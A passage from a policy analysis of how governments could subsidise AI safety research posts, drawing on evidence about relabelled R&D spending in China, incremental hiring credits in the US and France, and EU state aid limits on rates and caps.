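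Taking back tax benefits after a serious failure would give companies a reason to do safety work that succeeds. But the government could take them back only after the harm had happened, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company would leave little to recover.

*Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development*, a 2021 Belfer Center policy brief by Jake Taylor, proposes a tax credit that resembles a wage subsidy. The credit would reduce a company's tax in proportion to the number of research staff it employs in fields of public benefit, though the brief does not discuss AI safety. Taylor notes that the existing research credit covers work on better-targeted advertising and on highlighting controversial social media posts, regardless of any harm these may do. He therefore proposes that government bodies choose the eligible fields and types of researcher, with advice from scientists,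 businesses and the public.

The researchers would have to work in the United States on joint projects with a government agency or an approved consortium. Small companies, such as those with fewer than 50 employees, could save unused credits for later years or pass them on to a buyer. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could play the agency's role for AI safety, since it already employs people who test models.

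Taylor does not discuss how to catch companies that pass off other work as eligible. Joint projects would offer some protection, because agency staff would see what the company's researchers do. Companies would also report which staff they claim for and what those staff work on. Taylor wants the government to measure the quality of research staff as well as their number, since he expects companies to aim for whatever it measures.

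### Relabelled research in China

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much relabelling a generous tax break can produce. It studies Chinese manufacturers under InnoCom, which lowers a company's income tax rate to 15% if its research spending reaches a certain share of its sales. Before 2008, the threshold was 5% for every company. A reform then changed it to 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3% for larger companies. The standard tax rate after the reform was 25%, so a company had a lot to gain from just reaching its threshold.

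Chen and colleagues used tax records covering about 300,000 companies a year from 2008 to 2011. Many companies reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their own size, but they did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies, which previously had other tax breaks, began to cluster at 3% only after the reform removed those breaks. Both patterns suggest that companies were responding to the tax cut.

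The researchers estimated how many companies would have reported each level of research spending without the programme. By this estimate, among companies close enough to the threshold to respond, the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by about 25% at large companies, 17% at medium-sized ones and 10% at small ones.

Some of this increase came from companies relabeling other expenses as research. Chinese accounting rules count research as an administrative expense, alongside costs such as office salaries and business travel. Companies' other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold, which should not have happened if they had simply done more research. At large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, equal to 26% of the research spending they needed to qualify. It was 1.3% of sales at medium-sized companies and 1.4% at small ones.

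For example, a company with sales of 300 million yuan must spend 9 million yuan on research to qualify. If it spends only 7 million, it can reclassify 2 million yuan of office costs as research and reach the threshold without doing new research. If its profit is 30 million yuan, its tax falls from 7.5 million to 4.5 million.

The fall in other expenses does not by itself prove relabelling, because companies may have moved money from administration to real research or counted research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs. They fitted it to the clustering, the fall in expenses and the relationship between research and productivity. Productivity helps distinguish real research from relabelled costs because only real research should raise it. They estimated that 24.2% of reported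 research spending was relabelled.

The share could be lower for AI safety, because a Chinese company that reached its threshold paid a lower tax rate on all its profits, which is a stronger temptation than a subsidy worth a quarter of one salary. But it could also be higher, because alignment work is harder to tell from commercial training than a researcher is from an office manager.

The credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation could create a similar threshold. A developer qualifies only if its eligible spending exceeds last year's, but Haykel's example applies the 25% rate to all of that spending, not just the increase. Suppose a developer spent $40 million on safety research last year and plans to spend $39.5 million this year. By relabelling $600,000 of ordinary engineering as safety research, it would exceed last year's total and receive a tax credit of about $10 million.

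### Checking the claims

Companies in China's programme had to apply and undergo a special audit, and after 2008 the science ministry, the finance ministry and the national tax authority certified them jointly. The 24.2% estimate comes from the period after that reform, so a lot of relabelling continued despite these checks. The tax authority held invoices from companies' trading partners, which made it hard to invent expenses. But auditors found it much harder to spot a real expense in the wrong category.

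The programme also required 10% of a company's workforce to be research workers, and Chen and colleagues note that tax authorities struggle to verify the make-up of a company's staff. A wage subsidy would face the same difficulty, because payroll records do not show who works on safety.

Prior approval and audits probably still helped. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary credit encourages research better when companies have little incentive to relabel. When relabelling is common, a programme like InnoCom can produce more real research for the same money, because officials concentrate on fewer companies and raise the cost of relabelling. This result comes from a model rather than a direct comparison of audited and unaudited companies.

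With so few frontier developers, expert review of every post looks affordable. If each of the 373 posts in Glass.ai's count took an expert one day to assess, two full-time reviewers could finish in a year. Even at $500,000 each, they would cost $1 million, or about 2% of the $47 million needed to subsidize every post at $125,000. The reviewers would need to understand the research and have no ties to the claimants, and such people are scarce. They would also have to check the finished work, because a company can move a researcher to another project after the government approves the post.

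A rule based on hours would need time records, but the company that benefits from those records would also keep them. Reviewers could use them to catch a company that claimed the same hours twice, but not to decide whether an hour spent training a model to follow instructions was safety work. There seems to be no good evidence on how far time records would prevent companies from relabelling other work as safety work. Reviewers could compare the time records with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as logs of each researcher's experiments.

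California's new register of AI auditors might seem to be a list of eligible outside evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, the law that creates the register, in September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, argues in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an AI auditor as a person or organisation that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or have an interest in the company that would compromise their independence, though they may accept a reasonable fee. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who had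 a major role in its subject at that company during the previous 12 months.

These rules exclude a developer's own safety staff, so the register could not be used to assess claims for in-house posts. It is also a weak test of outside evaluators. Auditors submit a description of their services and methods, but registration is not a state endorsement. They must follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A firm could register even if it mainly checks compliance paperwork, and a group that researches dangerous capabilities might have no reason to register.

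A companion law, SB 813, comes closer to what a subsidy would need. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the law creates a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to get an audit.

After signing both laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A subsidy that began before then would need its own list of approved evaluators.

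The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to require independent auditors on site at frontier developers. A subsidy limited to a developer's own payroll would not cover these auditors.

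## Paying only for posts that would not otherwise exist

Officials can check whether an employee really works on safety. It is much harder to find out whether the company would have hired that employee without the subsidy, because only the company knows its plans and it has an incentive to deny that it would have. Governments therefore rely on indirect rules. The most common is to pay only for growth in the number of posts above an earlier level, called the baseline.

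### Four rules for the same employers

In the worked example, employers have 1,000 safety posts this year and would have 1,200 next year without a subsidy. Suppose now that pay stays the same and that a subsidy of $125,000 per post, which cuts the cost of a post by 25%, leads employers to create another 120 posts, twice as many as in the earlier case. They would then have 1,320 posts, 10% more than without the subsidy.

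A volume subsidy pays for all 1,320 posts and costs $165 million. Only 120 of those posts would not exist without the subsidy, so the government spends $1.375 million for each one, or 11 times the $125,000 it pays per post.

An incremental subsidy with a fixed baseline of 1,000 pays for 320 posts and costs $40 million, or about $333,000 per extra post. Employers have as much reason to hire as under the volume subsidy, because one more post still brings in $125,000. The government saves $125 million by not paying for the 1,000 posts that already existed, but 62.5% of the money it spends still goes to the 200 posts that employers would have added anyway.

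If officials knew that employers would reach 1,200 posts without help, they could set the baseline there and spend only $15 million. But they would have to guess the number, and they could also set it too high. Suppose they choose 1,200 and employers would have reached only 1,100. Employers would then have to add 100 posts at full cost before the government paid for any, and most of them probably wouldn't.

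A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If there are 1,000 posts at the start and the number grows by 20% a year without any subsidy, there will be 2,074 after four years, and a baseline of 1,000 will exclude fewer than half of them. New companies have a baseline of zero, so they receive a volume subsidy. An established developer could get the same subsidy by hiring through a new subsidiary, unless the law counts all the companies in a group together.

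### Why a rising baseline weakens the incentive

Using last year's number of posts as the baseline keeps it up to date, but every post an employer adds this year raises its baseline for next year.

Suppose an employer adds a post for one year only. It receives $125,000 this year. Next year its baseline is one post higher, so it receives $125,000 less than it otherwise would. At a discount rate of 10%, that later loss is worth $113,636 today. The employer's net gain is $11,364, or about 2.3% of a $500,000 salary. If s is the rate of subsidy and r is the discount rate, the incentive that remains is:

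s − s ÷ (1 + r) = s × r ÷ (1 + r)

With s at 25% and r at 10%, this comes to 2.3%. The result is the same for a permanent post. The employer receives $125,000 once, in the first year, but pays the salary every year. At a 10% discount rate, a $500,000 salary paid every year from now on has a present value of $5.5 million, and $125,000 is 2.3% of that.

If employers respond in proportion, an incentive of 2.3% produces about 11 extra posts instead of 120. The government then pays $26 million to subsidize 211 posts, or about $2.4 million per extra post. This rule costs less in total than the fixed baseline but is far worse value. The calculation assumes that employers keep growing and look ahead to next year. Employers who ignored the future would respond as they do to the fixed baseline, but a frontier developer's finance department is unlikely to ignore it.

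A government could avoid the problem by raising the baseline on a schedule set in advance, such as 20% a year. An employer's hiring would then not affect its own baseline, so the full 25% incentive would remain. But the government would have to forecast growth in a field where nobody agrees on the current number of posts.

The fourth rule subsidizes all of an employer's posts if it has more than it had last year, and none otherwise. Haykel's example of the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation works this way. The employers in the example would have grown from 1,000 posts to 1,200 without the subsidy, so they pass the test anyway and the government pays $165 million.

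| Rule | Posts paid for | Cost | Extra posts | Cost per extra post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every post | 1,320 | $165 million | 120 | $1.375 million |
| Posts above a fixed 1,000 | 320 | $40 million | 120 | $333,000 |
| Posts above last year's level | 211 | $26 million | 11 | $2.4 million |
| Every post, if the total exceeds last year's | 1,320 | $165 million | 120 | $1.375 million |

The pass-or-fail test affects only employers that would not otherwise expand their safety work. Such an employer could pass by relabelling a little ordinary work as safety work, as could the developer that planned to cut its safety research from $40 million to $39.5 million.

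### The New Jobs Tax Credit

The United States tried an incremental subsidy for jobs of every kind in 1977 and 1978. Under the New Jobs Tax Credit, a company could claim if its employment grew by more than 2% over the previous year. For each employee above that threshold, it received half of the first $4,200 in wages, up to $2,100. A company that grew from 100 employees to 110 could have claimed up to $16,800 for the eight above 102. The credit was limited to about $100,000 per company, so a large employer soon received nothing more for additional hiring.

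This was a rising baseline, so companies that hired in 1977 reduced what they could claim in 1978. The credit ended after 1978, so hiring in that year did not reduce any later claim. A rising baseline therefore does less harm in a one- or two-year scheme than in a ten-year one.

Bishop's *Employment in Construction and Distribution Industries* uses employment data over time to estimate the credit's effect. Construction and retailing added more than a million jobs between mid-1977 and mid-1978, and Bishop attributes between 150,000 and 670,000 of them to the credit. At least a third of the growth, and possibly more than 85%, would therefore have happened anyway. The range is hard to narrow because companies across the economy could claim the credit, leaving no comparable group without it.

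Bishop also found support for the prediction that the credit would shorten the working week. The credit applied only to the first $4,200 of each person's wages, so a company could earn more credit by hiring two people part-time than one full-time. A subsidy for safety posts could avoid this incentive by counting full-time equivalents.

In the years before 2011, US politicians considered several new hiring incentives that borrowed from the 1977 design. An analysis in Tax Notes (2011) concludes that incremental credits could raise employment but may raise it less in practice than in theory.

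Credits without a baseline can also create few jobs. The later Targeted Jobs Tax Credit rewarded US employers for hiring people from particular groups. *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit create jobs at subsidized firms?* (Bishop, 1993) estimates that each subsidised hire produced only 0.13 to 0.3 new jobs at the company, so at least 70% of the credits went to employers for workers they would have hired anyway. At the same rate, a $125,000 safety subsidy would cost between about $417,000 and $960,000 per extra post.

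### A surprise hiring credit in France

The best evidence that a hiring subsidy can be cheap comes from France during the financial crisis. On 4 December 2008, the French president announced that companies with fewer than ten employees would pay no employer social contributions on new hires at the minimum wage until the end of 2009. The relief was smaller for higher wages and ended at 1.6 times the minimum wage. It cut the cost of a full-time minimum-wage worker by 12% and was worth at most €2,400 over a year.

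The credit had no employment baseline, so a company could claim for a new employee even if its total employment was falling. It could not claim if it had recently made someone redundant from the same job. Each contract had to last at least a month.

*The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) compared companies with six to ten employees, which could claim the credit, with slightly larger ones that could not. Employment in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the credit. In 2009, the credit raised employment growth in the smaller companies by about 0.8 percentage points, or about 5,200 jobs. The researchers found no rise in wages and no sign that companies had dismissed people to replace them with subsidised staff. According to their summary for VoxEU, the small companies did not grow more slowly after the credit ended, so they had not merely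 hired people a few months early. Carcillo worked for the French finance ministry when it introduced the credit, but the results come from administrative records of nearly all private employers.

Each job created cost the government about €700 a month, a quarter of the average wage. But the government saved about the same amount in benefits for people who would otherwise have been out of work, so the net cost was about zero. These savings would be negligible for safety researchers, who rarely claim unemployment benefit.

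In November 2009, the companies in the study received €3.6 million. No employee could bring in more than about €200 a month, so the companies must have been claiming for at least 18,000 people. If the credit created 5,200 jobs, at least 70% of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. The scheme was still good value because each payment was small and most existing employees did not qualify. According to IZA, which published the study, the researchers estimate that the credit would have worked even better if companies could have claimed only for net job creation.

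Cahuc and colleagues then used a model of the labour market to work out what other versions of the credit would cost for each job created:

| Version of the credit | Cost per job, as a share of the wage |
|---|---|
| One year, a small group of companies | 25% |
| Permanent, a small group of companies | 97% |
| Permanent, all companies, fixed wages | 103% |
| Permanent, all companies, wages that can rise | 217% |

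A permanent credit costs about four times as much because the government keeps paying for new employees. At the end of November 2009, about 26% of employees at the participating companies were subsidized hires, but in a permanent scheme, companies eventually claim for almost everyone they employ. The researchers also expect any such credit to cost more per job for better-paid workers, since employers' demand for them usually depends less on their cost.

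Surprise was important too. The French government kept the plan secret until the announcement, so companies could not postpone hiring to qualify. It also based the ten-employee limit on their average staff numbers between January and November 2008, which they could no longer change.

A safety subsidy that needed legislation would have no such element of surprise. A developer about to hire a researcher in December could wait until January and collect $125,000. If the baseline were the number of posts at the end of December, waiting would also lower it by one and allow a second payment. Legislators could remove this second advantage by setting the baseline at a date before the bill became public.

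### A credit for hiring new PhDs

France also subsidised research posts through its general research tax credit. From 1999, a company could claim extra for hiring someone with a PhD into research on their first permanent contract, provided its total headcount was no lower than in the previous year. The contract rule discouraged companies from hiring someone just long enough to claim. The headcount rule was a weak version of the pass-or-fail test, because a company only had to avoid shrinking.

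The extra support was small at first but became very generous. From 2008, most companies could claim 60% of the cost of employing the new researcher, plus another 60% for running costs, for two years. Together these came to 120% of the employment cost, so a company with low running costs could profit from the hire. The number of companies claiming the support rose from 255 in 2005 to 1,539 in 2013.

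The headcount rule did little to ensure that the posts were additional. A company with 50 employees that replaced a departing engineer with a new PhD graduate still qualified, even though it had created no post. Large companies could lose the support because of job cuts that had nothing to do with research. In 2014, the government changed the test to cover research staff only. This made it easier for large companies to claim, and stopped companies from making up for cuts in their laboratories by hiring salespeople.

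*Évaluation de l'impact du dispositif « jeunes docteurs » du crédit d'impôt recherche* (Margolis and Miotti, 2015) followed people for about five years after they left French education in 2004. It estimated how much each reform of France's research tax credit had increased a graduate's probability of finding a permanent research job in a company within that time. The 2004 reform changed only the general credit, while the 2006 and 2008 reforms also increased the extra support for PhDs.

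| Qualification | 2004 and 2006 reforms | 2008 reform | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering degree only | 27.8% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Engineering degree and PhD | 9.3% | 18.5% | 33.8% |
| PhD in a field that engineers also choose | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| PhD in another field | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The 2008 reform mainly helped engineers who also had a PhD and did little for other PhD graduates. Engineers without a PhD found research jobs more slowly after the reform. Margolis and Miotti conclude that the extra support had a modest effect and that companies mostly hired engineers with a PhD in place of engineers without one.

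The study has some weaknesses. Many people in the 2004 group had already found permanent jobs by 2008, and the reform coincided with the financial crisis and also made the general credit more generous. But Salies's *L'impact du CIR sur l'emploi dans la R&D du secteur privé*, a later review of several evaluations, also describes the support as a windfall for engineers with a PhD.

A safety subsidy could cause the same kind of substitution. If it covered only staff with a PhD in machine learning, for example, a developer might hire a candidate with a PhD instead of an equally good candidate without one, and its safety team would be no larger than without the subsidy.

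France abolished the extra support in February 2025, and companies can now claim only the ordinary research credit for new PhDs. The government expected to save €90 million, which is about 1.2% of the research credit's total cost, according to Assemblée nationale documents.

Salies opposed the decision in his foreword to ABG's *Etude d'impact de la suppression du dispositif Jeune Docteur* (2025). He argues that the support was cheap, helped PhD graduates find work sooner and had stricter conditions than the rest of the research credit. He asks why the government did not limit it to small and medium-sized companies instead.

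ABG, which promotes the employment of PhDs, surveyed 163 companies a few months after the abolition. On average, they had cut the number of PhDs they planned to hire from 2.2 to 1. If all 2,534 companies that had used the support did the same, there would be about 3,040 fewer posts. That is hard to believe, because it would mean one post lost for every €30,000 the government saved, even though the scheme had refunded more than a researcher's whole salary. The respondents were mostly young, research-intensive companies that had used the support, and they had an interest in showing that its loss would hurt. About half of the companies still expected to recruit, mainly engineers and master's graduates instead of PhDs, which fits the substitution that Margolis and Miotti found.

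### Research jobs in small French companies

France's general research credit is a more direct test of volume subsidies, because it changed from an incremental credit to a volume credit. Until 2003, it paid 50% of the increase in a company's research spending over the previous two years. Using the formula for a rising baseline and a 10% discount rate, that was worth only about 5% to 7% of the spending, depending on how the two years counted toward the baseline. The government began moving to a volume credit in 2004 and completed the change in 2008. From then, it paid 30% of all research spending up to €100 million and 5% of anything above that. The credit's annual cost rose elevenfold between 2003 and 2010, to €5 billion.

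In *The effect of R&D subsidies and tax incentives on employment*, Dortet-Bernadet and Sicsic (2017) examined small companies in research-intensive industries. They counted all public support for research, but most of the increase in support came from the tax credit. They estimated how employers respond to the cost of highly qualified staff and compared companies that received support with similar ones that had not yet received any.

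Among companies that existed in 2007, only 24% of the additional support from 2008 to 2010 paid for new highly qualified jobs, with a plausible range of 18% to 34%. In 2010, the additional support was enough to pay for 2,140 jobs but created only 830. In effect, the companies used public money for about 1,310 jobs they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

The volume subsidy in the AI safety example does somewhat better, since salaries for the 120 extra posts come to $60 million, or 36% of the $165 million the government spends. If that share were 24%, the government would spend about $2.1 million for each extra $500,000 post. The French figure was lower still for information technology companies, at 15%, but reached 43% for scientific and technical companies.

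The additional support created 210 jobs in 2008, 440 in 2009 and 830 in 2010, although the amount of support grew by only about 30%. Companies need time to plan research and recruit people, so an evaluation after one year would probably make a safety subsidy look worse than it is.

For companies that already existed in 2003, the corresponding share for 2004 to 2010 was 63%. This is weak evidence that the older, partly incremental credit was better targeted, because the period includes the first three years of the volume credit, and after 2008 companies faced both a financial crisis and much higher rates of support. In 2010, public money covered half of the research spending of the smallest companies that claimed the credit, which left less research for additional support to encourage. Most earlier French studies, which largely left out very small companies, found that each euro of credit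 added about a euro of research or slightly more.

### Developers that would grow anyway

A wage subsidy is less likely to create extra safety posts at frontier developers than at the small French companies. When a developer's revenue grows fast, it hires more staff of most kinds, including safety staff, so even an incremental subsidy pays mostly for hiring that would have happened anyway.

Take a developer that has 100 safety posts, and suppose again that the subsidy adds 10% to whatever number it would otherwise have. The government pays $125,000 for each post above 100:

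| Growth without the subsidy | Posts without it | Posts with it | Cost | Cost per extra post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 | $1.25 million | $125,000 |
| 20% | 120 | 132 | $4 million | $333,000 |
| 50% | 150 | 165 | $8.1 million | $542,000 |
| 100% | 200 | 220 | $15 million | $750,000 |

If the developer's safety team would have doubled anyway, 83% of the money paid under a fixed baseline goes to posts that the subsidy did not create. The fixed baseline still costs less per extra post than the volume subsidy, which costs $1.375 million at any rate of growth, but the difference shrinks every year.

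One remedy is for the government to pay only for safety posts above a fixed share of the workforce, such as the share of about 3% that Glass.ai found at four developers. If a developer grew from 4,000 employees to 6,000, its baseline would rise from 120 safety posts to 180, and it would receive nothing for keeping its safety staff at 3%. However, every employee hired outside safety would also raise the baseline by 0.03 posts, costing the company up to $3,750 a year in lost subsidy. This would very slightly discourage hiring capability researchers, which some supporters of a safety subsidy might welcome, but it would apply equally to cleaners and accountants. A company could also avoid this loss by using contractors.

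Rich companies may respond less to a subsidy because they can already afford the posts they want. Dortet-Bernadet and Sicsic cite studies from the Netherlands, Italy and Québec in which research support worked better for small companies than for large ones. A Spanish study of tax incentives found the reverse, so company size alone does not show how a company will respond.

Officials could also ask a developer to submit its hiring plan before it knows the terms of the subsidy, and then pay only for posts beyond the plan. This might work once, but afterwards every developer would have a reason to understate its hiring plans.

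The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to measure a subsidy's effect. Cahuc and colleagues could measure the effect of the French credit because tens of thousands of companies fell on either side of a size limit. No such comparison is possible among a few developers that differ from one another and are growing at different rates. A government could get better evidence from smaller safety companies, if there were enough of them, by offering the subsidy to some a year before the others.

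### Posts that the law will require

When a law requires safety work, a company must employ people or pay someone else to do it, with or without a subsidy. In Illinois, SB 315 introduces audits of AI developers from 2028. Developers will need staff to give outside auditors test results, records and explanations. From 2028, a subsidy for those staff would mostly fund work that the law already requires.

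Suppose that, without a subsidy, new legal duties would lead employers to have 1,250 safety posts instead of 1,200. If the total with the subsidy stays at 1,320, the subsidy creates 70 posts instead of 120, but the government spends as much as before. Each extra post then costs $2.4 million under a volume subsidy, or $571,000 with a fixed baseline of 1,000.

But a legal duty does not make every related post deadweight. The law usually sets a minimum, which a developer could meet with one overworked evaluator. A subsidy could still pay for a larger team that looks for dangers the auditor never asks about. It could also lead developers to hire earlier. If an annual subsidy of $125,000 leads a developer to fill a post at the start of 2027 instead of 2028, the public gains a year of safety work for $125,000. If the subsidy continues for nine more years, the government will have paid $1.25 million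 for that same extra year of work.

The subsidy should therefore end, or the baseline should rise, when a duty takes effect. Excluding individual posts would be difficult, because an evaluator may use the same test to prepare for an audit and to advise on whether to release a model. It would be simpler for the regulator to estimate how many full-time staff a developer of a given size needs to comply and add that number to the baseline, although developers would argue for a low estimate.

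Raising the baseline also gives developers a new reason to oppose safety laws. If a developer receives the subsidy for 100 posts and a new duty covers the work of 30 of them, it loses $3.75 million a year. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, and the cost of complying would usually matter more. But for a small company that depends on the subsidy, the loss could change which laws it supports.

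## The rate of support and the limit on each post

After deciding which posts to count, a government has to decide how much to pay for each. The examples so far have used a rate of 25% with no upper limit. A government would probably set a cap per post (the most it pays for one job in a year), a cap per employer and a time limit. Together, these can reduce a 25% subsidy to a few percent of what a post costs.

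### A cap of $50,000 per post

A subsidy rate below 100% makes the employer share the cost. At 25%, a company still pays $375,000 of a $500,000 salary, so it has little reason to create a post it doesn't want. France's extra support for new PhDs covered up to 120% of the employment cost, so a company could create such a post without paying any of the cost itself.

A rate alone doesn't limit what the government pays for one person. The government would also pay a quarter of every raise, so a $100,000 raise would cost the company only $75,000. A cap on the subsidy for each post solves both problems, because once the subsidy reaches the cap, the company pays all of any further raise.

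A subsidy of 25% with a cap of $50,000 per post reaches the cap at a salary of $200,000. A small outside evaluator that pays $200,000 for a post receives the full 25%, while a frontier developer that pays $500,000 receives 10%. METR would do only somewhat better than the developers, because its advertised salaries start at $286,000, and $50,000 is 17% of that.

Suppose a developer has ten posts at $500,000 each, and a group of small evaluators has ten between them at $200,000 each. Without the cap, the developer would receive $1.25 million and the evaluators $500,000 in total. The cap reduces the developer's subsidy to $500,000 and leaves the evaluators' total unchanged.

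In the worked example, every post costs $500,000 and employers would have 1,200 posts without a subsidy. The 25% subsidy leads them to create another 120. If pay stays the same and employers respond in proportion, a 10% subsidy would lead them to create 48.

| | No cap | $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per post | $125,000 | $50,000 |
| Extra posts | 120 | 48 |
| Cost of subsidising every post | $165 million | $62.4 million |
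| Cost per extra post | $1.375 million | $1.3 million |
| Cost of subsidising posts above a fixed 1,000 | $40 million | $12.4 million |
| Cost per extra post | $333,000 | $258,000 |

The cap cuts the cost of the volume subsidy by 62%, but each extra post costs nearly as much as before. A smaller payment saves money on the 1,200 posts that would exist anyway, but it also leads employers to create fewer new ones. If the payment per post is a, employers create 120 × a ÷ $125,000 extra posts, and the cost of each one is:

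$1.25 million + a

The $1.25 million is deadweight, and it stays the same whatever the cap. A fixed baseline of 1,000 posts reduces it to about $208,000, because the government then pays for only 200 posts that would have existed anyway. A cap limits spending and shifts support towards lower-paying employers, but under the volume subsidy it also raises the share of subsidised posts that would have existed anyway from 91% to 96%.

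Developers may respond less than assumed in the example, because salary is only part of what a researcher costs them. For a researcher with a salary of $440,000 and $1.5 million in stock, the $50,000 cap is 2.6% of the total. The cap also covers a smaller share of salary as pay rises. If a $500,000 salary grew by 10% a year, the cap would fall from 10% of it to about 6% after five years.

### Limits on each employer and on time

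A cap per employer keeps one large developer from taking most of the budget, but it works badly with a volume subsidy. Suppose the cap is $5 million a year, enough for 100 posts at $50,000 each. Anthropic, with 119 safety staff by Glass.ai's count, would collect the full $5 million for people it already employs and nothing for the next person it hired. If the subsidy covered only posts above a baseline of 119, the same $5 million would support Anthropic's next 100 hires.

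A time limit keeps the government from paying indefinitely for a post that has become a normal part of the company. Suppose the government supports each post for two years and the post lasts for five. The table gives the total subsidy over the five years, and its share of the salary:

| Limits | $500,000 post | $200,000 post |
|---|---|---|
| 25% rate only | $625,000 (25%) | $250,000 (25%) |
| With a cap of $50,000 a year | $250,000 (10%) | $250,000 (25%) |
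| With a two-year limit as well | $100,000 (4%) | $100,000 (10%) |
| If the employer has already reached its own cap | $0 | $0 |

An employer that looks five years ahead would treat the subsidy for a $500,000 post as a 4% discount. If all employers did so and responded in proportion, the 48 extra posts would fall to about 19. An employer that needs someone for only two years still gets 10%, so the time limit favours short posts. These suit a project such as building a new test for dangerous abilities, but not research that takes many years.

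### Companies that owe no tax

Under the cap of $50,000 per post, a start-up with ten safety researchers on $500,000 each would earn tax credits of $500,000 a year. If it makes a loss, an ordinary credit brings it nothing that year. The law might let it save the credit for later, but if it first owes enough tax five years from now, the $500,000 is worth about $310,000 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the company closes before then, it gets nothing.

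A refundable credit gives the start-up the $500,000 in cash. Legislators could instead let it sell the credit to a profitable company, one of the options Haykel mentions for developers that operate at a loss. The buyer would want a discount. If it paid 90 cents on the dollar, the start-up would receive $450,000, the buyer would gain $50,000 and the government would still lose $500,000 in tax. A refundable credit gets more of the public money to the employer of the safety staff, but it is also more attractive to fraudsters, since a sham company could collect cash without earning a profit.

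A developer that makes a loss may owe no tax on profits, but if it has just raised billions from investors, it doesn't need government cash to pay a safety researcher. Legislators could make the credit refundable only for small companies, but this would weaken the incentive for large loss-making developers to hire safety staff.

### When to pay and when to ask for the money back

The timing of payments also affects what a subsidy is worth. Suppose the subsidy for a post is $50,000 a year for two years. The government could pay $12,500 at the end of each quarter, $50,000 at the end of each year, or the full $100,000 once the post has lasted two years.

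| Timing | Value today at a 10% discount rate | Value today at a 25% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | $90,000 | $78,400 |
| Yearly | $86,800 | $72,000 |
| Once, after two years | $82,600 | $64,000 |

The lower discount rate might suit a large developer that can raise money easily, and the higher one a small company that can't. At those rates, waiting for a single payment instead of quarterly ones costs the developer 8% of the subsidy's value and the small company 18%. The small company also has to pay two years of salary before it receives any of the subsidy.

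Late payment protects the government if the post doesn't last. If the company cuts the post after 18 months, the government will have paid $75,000 under the quarterly schedule, $50,000 under the yearly one and nothing under the last. To get the money back, it needs a clawback rule, which requires the employer to repay support for a post it cuts too soon. A government can recover money from a large developer by deducting it from the next payment, but it will probably recover nothing from a start-up that has run out of money.

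An all-or-nothing rule would be harsh. A company could lose $100,000 because a researcher chose to resign after 23 months. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014) has a gentler rule for wage subsidies that help disadvantaged people into work, reducing the subsidy in proportion if the job ends early. On that principle, a company would receive $75,000 for a safety post that lasted 18 months out of 24.

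The same regulation requires such hires either to increase the company's total number of employees or to fill a post left vacant by, for example, resignation, retirement or dismissal for misconduct, so a company can't make someone redundant and claim for the replacement. A safety subsidy could have a similar rule, letting a company keep the money if it refilled a post within a few months and requiring it to repay some if it abolished the post.

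A clawback should depend on the size of the whole safety team. Otherwise a developer could keep ten subsidised researchers and dismiss ten others without repaying anything. The repayment also shouldn't be so large that it discourages hiring, since a company unsure whether it will need an evaluator in two years may not create the post. Quarterly payments to small companies, with the last one held back until the end, would be a reasonable compromise.

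### What EU law allows

State aid rules restrict how governments in the European Union can set these rates. Public money that favours particular companies usually counts as state aid, and a government normally has to notify the European Commission and wait for approval. The regulation exempts certain kinds of aid from this requirement if they stay within set maximums. Each country decides whether to offer any support.

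The exemption for wage subsidies covers only workers with disabilities and "disadvantaged" workers. The second group includes anyone aged 15 to 24 or over 50, and anyone who finished full-time education within the past two years and has not yet had a regular paid job. A government could pay half of such a person's wages for 12 months, even if the person was a talented machine learning graduate. But many experienced safety researchers would not qualify, so a government would have to support their posts in another way.

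The main options are aid for research projects, which can pay for staff, aid for training, and aid for secondments, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation with a right to return. The percentages are the largest share of eligible costs that a government can cover before any bonuses:

| Type of aid | Large company | Medium-sized company | Small company | Most aid without Commission approval |
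|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 100% | 100% | 100% | €55 million per project |
| Industrial research | 50% | 60% | 70% | €35 million per project |
| Experimental development | 25% | 35% | 45% | €25 million per project |
| Training | 50% | 60% | 70% | €3 million per training project |
| Secondment of highly qualified staff | None | 50% | 50% | €10 million per project |

The limits in euros for research and secondment apply to each company, while the training limit applies to the whole training project. Governments may not artificially split a project to avoid these limits. The 25% rate in the worked example would be within every percentage limit for research and training.

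Fundamental research is work to gain new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view. Industrial research is work to gain knowledge for creating or significantly improving products, while experimental development applies existing knowledge to the same purpose. An interpretability researcher's work could fall into either of the first two categories, and a developer would have good reason to describe it as fundamental. The regulation has no separate category for safety, so a researcher who makes models more capable can qualify at the same rates.

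Evaluators fit these definitions less well. Testing can count as experimental development if its main purpose is to improve a product that is still being developed. An evaluator who tests a finished model only to advise on its release may therefore not qualify, though someone who invents a better test has a stronger claim.

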